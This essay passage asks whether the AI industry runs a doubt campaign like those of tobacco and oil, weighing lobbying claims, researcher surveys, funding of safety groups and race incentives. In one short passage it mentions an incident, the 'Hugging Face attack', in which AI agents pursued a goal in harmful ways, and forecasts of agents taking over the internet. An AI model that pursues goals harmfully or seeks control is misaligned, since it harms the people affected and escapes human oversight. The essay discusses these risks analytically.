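The British policy scholar Geoff Mulgan thinks AI companies do not want real rules. *The AI distraction machine* (Mulgan, 2026) lists seven moves, three of which bear on the comparison with climate doubt. He says companies "amplify" distant dangers, "feint" by calling for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private, and "block" any institution strong enough to oppose them. He thinks the summits and open letters since 2015 changed almost nothing. He estimates that the industry spent over $40 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

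This accusation comes closest to the third mark of a doubt campaign, because it alleges that companies tell the public one thing and officials another. Mulgan's evidence does not establish it. The lobbying total does not show what the lobbyists asked for, and he treats very different people as one group. Altman has asked the United Nations for standards, while OpenAI's president has backed super PACs that promote industry-friendly policies. That is a contradiction within one company, but both men acted publicly. Proving the accusation would require a company's private comments opposing a bill it had praised in public.

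### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, responds to all these suspicions in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the executives held these views before they had companies to promote, and that such plots would make no business sense.

He supports the first argument with a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority. He also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on deep learning and began warning the public in 2023. Others left jobs to warn the public, including Jacob Coxon,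 who quit Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions of dollars in shares.

The survey shows widespread concern, but its main figure may not be stable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the same research group asked 1,321 researchers a question with this wording in 2023, the median answer was 5 percent and the average was 16.2 percent. A minority gave very large numbers, which raised the average, but a median of 5 percent means that at most half can have answered 10 percent or higher. Opinion may have shifted within a year, or the difference may come from which researchers replied and how the question was asked.

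Survey results can depend heavily on who responds. At a public event at Harvard, an audience that had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject gave a median answer of about 50 percent to a similar question, ten times the researchers' figure.

A total for all researchers also does not establish Alexander's claim that those outside companies worry as much as those inside. His examples are selective, because worried employees have more reason to leave and speak out than contented ones. Hinton worked at Google until he resigned, so he was less independent of the industry than Alexander suggests. The third winner of the award, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried.

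Alexander's second argument is stronger, at least for Amodei. In October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long recorded discussion about the danger of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in an interview that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety. He could not have been trying to raise Anthropic's share price on either occasion.

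Historians looked for this kind of evidence in Exxon's files, and here it shows that an executive's public views match earlier ones. It does not clear everyone. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI adviser, says that Greg Brockman, the company's president, responded to a 2017 proposal for cooperation among AI developers by asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win. Even when a founder's fears are sincere, the company's marketing department can use them for promotion.

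### Is the alarm itself a funded campaign?

Opponents of AI regulation have accused its supporters of running an organized campaign too. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports Weiss-Blatt's estimate that a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn of Skype, had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing extinction risk. Most of these donors belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

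Weiss-Blatt called Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, by far the largest donor. Its spokesperson replied that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. The foundation said it supported nonpartisan work on those risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, objected that the groups on the map were separate and often did not coordinate. He added that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the extinction that the donors talk about.

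Adelstein's observation is a good test of Sacks's theory. If a campaign about extinction had created the distrust, extinction should be high among people's concerns. Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents but only 39 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the two countries differ in so many ways, including what people can safely tell a pollster, that the gap is weak evidence about American donors.

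The $1 billion is still a large sum, roughly what 91 organizations opposed to climate action took in during one year in the early 2000s. Much of it paid for research, including work at OpenAI and Anthropic, just as the climate groups' income also paid for work on taxes and health care. Of the three marks, the donors meet the one for funding and partly meet the one for organization, but they want regulation sooner, not later. To mirror a doubt campaign, they would also need to have exaggerated a danger they privately thought small, or hidden their funding, and nobody has shown that they did either.

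Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, concedes that AI safety groups are well funded but argues that industry insiders and political organizations are promoting the claim that AI safety is a "psyop." After Coxon resigned, long Twitter threads and tabloid articles attacked people who warn about AI, and Johnston thought some of the articles looked planted. These attacks would resemble the one on Ben Santer, because they discredit the messenger instead of the evidence. If someone could show who paid for them, they would be the clearest AI equivalent of a doubt campaign, but Johnston's impression that some articles were planted is only a reason to investigate.

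### Measured warming and systems not yet built

By 1995 climate scientists could compare decades of temperature records with the pattern that greenhouse gases should produce, and the IPCC reported a human influence on the climate. Most forecasts of catastrophic AI, by contrast, concern systems that nobody has built. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that agents can pursue a goal in harmful ways, but whether agents could take over the internet depends on how fast capabilities grow, whether the faults persist and how well people defend themselves.

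Independent experts disagree about each of these. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the view of it as a separate, superintelligent species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say a middle ground with forecasters of rapid takeoff is hard to find because, they think, people committed to one worldview struggle even to understand the other.

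In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They disagree with Amodei about the consequences because they think people and organizations change too slowly for superintelligence to transform society by itself. Clinical trials, for example, would still take years even if AI discovered drugs instantly. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has progressed rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Amodei, by contrast, thinks AI has already begun to speed up its own development.

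Both could be right, since an agent that writes most of a laboratory's code can speed up research even if it cannot write a good paper. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve, which should narrow the disagreement on this point.

Kapoor and colleagues doubt claims about superintelligence, but they want institutions reformed and do not ask governments to wait. They call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. A company that wanted no rules could quote their doubts and leave out their remedies, much as ExxonMobil used Lloyd Keigwin's temperature data without the context.

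Some disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled AI experts had little exposure to the field's basic concepts. That would be a reason to give their doubts less weight, but people already worried about AI are also more likely to study the subject. The dispute can also be bitter. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable, while Pinker maintained that he had offered reasonable arguments that the danger might be small.

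Researchers may agree more about policy than about probabilities, since someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can still want more time. In a newer survey, more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

Wide disagreement makes manufactured doubt harder to detect. Suppose a company puts forward an expert who calls a danger unproven. If 95 percent of specialists accept the danger, a company that picked experts at random would choose a doubter 5 percent of the time, while one running a doubt campaign would always choose one. Seeing a doubter therefore makes the odds of a campaign 20 times higher, but only twice as high if specialists are evenly split. Someone who initially thought a campaign was 10 percent likely would raise that estimate to 69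 percent in the first case and 18 percent in the second.

When ExxonMobil said in 2001 that there was no consensus on what caused long-term climate trends, anyone could compare the statement with the IPCC's report, but an AI company that said there was no consensus on extinction risk would be describing the field correctly. Judge Kessler also lacked a clear consensus against which to check the cigarette makers' statements from before 1964, and she relied on what the companies had written privately. Internal documents would also be the decisive evidence about an AI company suspected of downplaying or exaggerating the risk.

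### Accepting the risk and racing anyway

An industry spreads doubt to make a government believe that acting would prevent less harm. The AI industry may not need to do this, because a government can believe the warnings and still refuse to slow AI development.

Suppose two countries are racing to develop AI, and officials in one of them see a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost their country $10 trillion. If they slow down alone, the chance falls only to 9 percent, which is worth $100 billion. They expect losing their lead to cost $300 billion, so they race. If both countries slowed down, the chance would fall to 3 percent, a gain of $700 billion, and the only cost would be $100 billion in delayed growth. A doubt campaign that halved all these probabilities would not change either conclusion. Slowing down alone would be worth even less, and slowing down together would still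 be worth $350 billion, more than the $100 billion it would cost.

In this example the obstacle is the rival, and a company that opposed limits would do better to talk about the rival than to dispute the science. Trump has made the argument about rivals. Sinha reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins," and that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. He also used doubt that month, calling fears of AI a hoax, but he continued to oppose strict regulation after he stopped denying the risk.

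Senators made a similar objection to Kyoto, refusing to accept limits that developing countries would escape. But a country that cut carbon alone mainly risked paying for little benefit, while officials who slow AI alone also fear that a rival will gain power over them. CFCs were the easiest case because the EPA estimated that American cuts were worth their cost even if no other country joined.

Some safety rules would reduce the American lead over China more than others. Alexander has argued that the United States has about ten times China's computing power and that safety rules add at most 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model, according to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a partly sympathetic reply. A 2 percent rise in cost would shrink a tenfold advantage only to about 9.8 times. This estimate covers rules such as testing, not a deliberate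 slowdown, which would reduce the lead more. Amodei believes that a coordinated slowdown could preserve the American lead, but it would have to be short enough that China did not catch up.

Governments can also fall behind without anyone misleading them. In 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. They agreed on little except that governments were failing to keep pace with AI.

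### Ozone, climate and AI side by side

| | Ozone | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers' public position | Evidence unproven, until 1986 | Evidence too uncertain and limits too costly | Some leading developers warn of catastrophe, while some investors question the evidence |
| State of the evidence | A calculation in 1974, measured losses by 1988 | Human influence reported in 1995 | Tests and incidents, plus forecasts about future systems |
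| Specialists | Largely agreed by 1988 | Largely agreed by the late 1990s | Divided |
| Who holds the data | Mostly public agencies and universities | Mostly public agencies and universities | Mostly the companies |
| Private views that contradict public ones | Little evidence | Good evidence for ExxonMobil and the Global Climate Coalition | No known evidence |
| Estimated American payoff from acting alone | Benefits far above costs | Costs far above benefits | Depends on rivals |

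The AI companies that call for limits resemble DuPont after 1986 more than they resemble the oil companies, because they too want rules that bind their competitors. But DuPont had a substitute to sell, while a slower pace would delay the product that Anthropic and OpenAI depend on. Acting on their warnings would therefore cost them more than it cost DuPont, and the warnings are easier to doubt if the companies don't act.

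DuPont's 1988 promise was also easier to check, because the company said it would stop making a particular chemical. Anthropic has so far promised access for evaluators, and the value of that access depends on whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. If they can, outsiders will be able to learn about what Anthropic knows privately, which they could not do with Exxon until journalists obtained its memos.
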